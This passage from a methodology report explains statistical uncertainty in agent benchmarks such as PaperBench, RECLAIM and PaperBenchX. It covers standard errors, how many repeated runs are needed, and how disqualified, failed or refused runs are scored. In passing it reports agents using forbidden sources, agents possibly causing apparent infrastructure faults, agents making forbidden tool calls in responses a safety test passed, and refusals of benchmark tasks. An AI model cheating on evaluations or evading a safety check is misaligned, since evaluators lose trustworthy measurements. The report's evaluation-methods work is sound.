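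The gap between the best and worst of the ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens while reasoning about a change to the web framework Django. One run then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched a whole folder and solved the task.

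Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, because an early difference has more time to grow. A reproduction run also has more sources of variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists tool errors, timeouts and the rules for retrying failed queries. The judge's grading can also involve chance, and so can the agent's own experiments, since training a neural network usually starts from random numbers.

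### What a standard error covers

Evaluators usually report this uncertainty as a standard error, which estimates how far an average would typically move if they repeated the whole measurement. For n passes whose averages have a standard deviation of s, it is:

standard error = s / √n

o3-mini's three passes with IterativeAgent averaged 10.4%, 8.2% and 7.1%. Their standard deviation is 1.7 points, so the standard error is 1.7 / √3, or about 1.0. Starace and colleagues report 0.8. Their standard errors for individual papers are about 18% too small, because they calculate the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs instead of by one less, and the same method gives 0.8 here.

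Another figure in PaperBench is further off. PaperBench reports Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with IterativeAgent as 16.1%, with a standard error of 0.1. But the three passes averaged 17.1%, 16.9% and 14.4%, which gives a standard error of about 0.9. The first two passes alone would give the published standard error of 0.1.

Even a correct standard error of this kind applies only to these 20 papers. Suppose an agent scored 40% on ten of them and 0% on the other ten in every pass. Its average would always be 20%, with a standard error of zero. On 20 new papers, it might score 40% on 14 and average 28%, or score 40% on only six and average 12%.

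To estimate the uncertainty for new papers, an evaluator has to use the variation between papers. o3-mini's average scores on the 20 papers have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the standard error is 9.6 / √20, or 2.1 points, more than twice the figure from repeated passes. This calculation treats the papers as a random sample, but PaperBench's papers are not one, partly because their authors had to agree to help with the rubrics.

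When two agents attempt the same papers, the evaluator can calculate the difference in their scores on each paper, then the mean difference and its standard error. By this method, o3-mini gained 5.9 points from the new scaffold, with a standard error of 2.1. The gain would probably carry over to similar papers, but its size is uncertain.

### How many repeats are enough

The number of passes needed depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. If a single pass has a standard deviation of σ and the true difference between two agents is d, each agent needs about:

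n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
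| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PaperBench has only 20 papers, so chance on one paper affects the average more than it would in a larger benchmark. o1 with IterativeAgent averaged 26.3%, 24.4% and 22.5% in three passes, a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With that much variation, three passes per agent are roughly enough to detect a five-point difference, but a two-point difference would need 15. At early-2025 prices, 15 passes with o1 would cost about $140,000. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three passes, but it shows that a gap of a couple of points is too small to rank two agents on PaperBench.

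Repeating runs on the same papers doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how an agent would perform on other papers. If an evaluator can do 60 runs, running 60 papers once each gives a better estimate of the agent's general ability than running 20 papers three times each, provided that enough suitable papers and rubrics exist.

Repeated runs show how reliable an agent is, which a benchmark that runs each task once can't do. In one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the software tasks in an average pass. With five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure is relevant to someone who can check the results and try again, and the 15.5% figure to someone who has to trust a single attempt.

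### Single runs in RECLAIM and PaperBenchX

With only one run per paper in RECLAIM, a difference between tiers could be due to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues tested this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reproduced 14 of 34 Run papers (41.2%) and 4 of 33 Reimplement papers (12.1%), or 18 of 67 (26.9%) overall. If the true rate were the same in both tiers, the standard error of the difference would be:

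√(0.269 × 0.731 × (1/34 + 1/33)) = 0.108

The observed difference is 0.291, so z = 0.291 / 0.108 = 2.7, which is above the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Because the two tiers contain different papers, this test allows for chance in the choice of papers as well as in the runs.

Neighbouring tiers are too close to separate, as the same calculation gives z = 1.2 for Run against Retrain and z = 1.5 for Retrain against Reimplement. Muse Spark 1.2, the next-best agent, has z = 1.1 even for Run against Reimplement. All four agents did worst on the Reimplement papers, which supports the overall pattern, but they attempted the same papers, so their results are not four independent tests.

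Salunkhe and colleagues don't rank agents in the same tier against each other when their results are similar. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall lead of four papers over Muse Spark 1.2 is also small enough to be due to chance.

The lead is even smaller in *PaperBenchX*, where GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks and Fable 5.1 reproduced 12. Each agent's full reproduction rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, three times the gap between the two rates, so the results don't show which agent is better.

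### Runs without an ordinary score

Some runs never receive an ordinary grade, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them:

| What happened | Benchmark | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a forbidden source | PaperBench | Score of zero |
| The infrastructure failed | PaperBench | Left out of the average |
| The auditor found a serious breach, such as a copied number | RECLAIM | Score of zero |
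| There was no graded run | RECLAIM | Score of zero |
| There was no result | *PaperBenchX* | Score of zero |
| Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 refused the task | *PaperBenchX* | Opus 5 tried it, and its work set the score |

Disqualified runs should count as zero, because leaving them out could reward cheating. On a paper about making language models smaller, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and 19.3%, and Starace and colleagues disqualified its other run for using a blacklisted source. Its average is 7.3% with that run counted as zero, but would be 11.0% if the run were left out. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for six of PaperBench's ten disqualifications, DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one.

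Leaving out a run makes more sense when the failure had nothing to do with the agent. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run failed because of an infrastructure fault, and the model's other two runs on that paper scored 3.0% and 5.6%. Those two average 4.3%, but counting the failed run as zero would have lowered the average to 2.9%. But an agent can cause what looks like an infrastructure fault, for instance by filling the machine's memory. An evaluator should therefore decide what counts as an infrastructure fault before seeing any scores, and repeat the affected run if possible.

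In RECLAIM, 25 of the 400 combinations of agent and paper had no graded run. With these counted as failures, the agents' reproduction rate was 18.3% (73 of 400), and excluding them would raise it to 19.5% (73 of 375). Counting them as failures makes little difference here, but it could matter a lot for an agent whose runs often crash.

Evaluators seldom report these choices. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents and found that none reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. The paper also regraded saved results under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, changing the definition of a pass lowered the pass rate from 34.2% to 13.3%, a larger difference than most changes of model or scaffold produce.

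### How refusals affect an average

Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the 93 tasks in *PaperBenchX*, Fable 5 refused 13, and the other agents refused none. When either Fable model refused a task, the evaluators passed it to Claude Opus 5 and counted Opus 5's score as the Fable model's. They reported the refusal rate separately.

Fable 5.1's published average is 58.17%. UniPat AI did not give Opus 5's average on the 11 refused tasks, but suppose it was 52.52%, the same as on the whole benchmark. Different rules would then have given:

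| Rule for the 11 refused tasks | Calculation | Fable 5.1's average |
|---|---|---|
| Use Opus 5's score | As published | 58.2% |
| Count them as zero | 58.17 − (11 × 52.52) / 93 | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | (93 × 58.17 − 11 × 52.52) / 82 | 58.9% |

If refusals counted as zero, Fable 5.1 would fall from second place to fourth, just behind Opus 5. If the evaluators instead excluded the 11 refused tasks, they would have to exclude them from every other agent's average too before comparing the agents. The actual effect of either change could be larger or smaller because difficulty varies widely between fields, with average scores ranging from 34% on radio filters to 84% on computational materials science.

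The published figure is a reasonable estimate of what a customer would get from Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as a backup. Counting refusals as zero measures what Fable 5.1 completed on its own. Neither figure measures what Fable 5.1 could have done on the refused tasks, which is what matters when a company uses the test to judge whether a model is dangerous. To measure that, the evaluator needs a version of the model trained without the usual refusals, like the one SecureBio tested for GPT-6 Astra.

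### What to publish with a score

A score is much easier to check when the evaluator publishes the result of every run. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60 individual scores with BasicAgent average 19.8%, below PaperBench's published figure of 21.0%.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of each run, the rule that turned the records into a score, and a list of what the score leaves out. Other researchers could then ask new questions without paying for new runs. In saved records from a safety test called GAP, they found that agents had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses that the test had certified as safe.

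Salunkhe and colleagues already publish much of this, including their prompts, the graded transcripts and the exact version of each model. For example, they ran MiniMax-M2.7 in a compressed 4-bit version, which may be weaker than the original, and readers could not tell from the model's name alone that it was compressed.

To compare a result with others, a reader needs at least the following:

| Item | Details to publish |
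|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, any compression, and reasoning settings |
| Scaffold | Name, version number, prompts, tools, and how it shortens the history |
| Sandbox | Hardware, memory, installed software, and network access |
| Limits | Every cap on time, steps, tokens, money and GPU-hours, including any limit on the clean rerun, and what the clock counts |
| Budget used | The share each run used, as well as the total |
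| How runs ended | The number that the agent ended, that reached a limit, and that stopped because of an error |
| Grading | The judge's version, and whether the evaluator reran the code |
| Repeats | Runs per paper, the score of each run, and whether the standard error covers repeated runs or different papers |
| Runs without an ordinary score | The number disqualified, lost, missing or refused, and how each kind counted towards the average |
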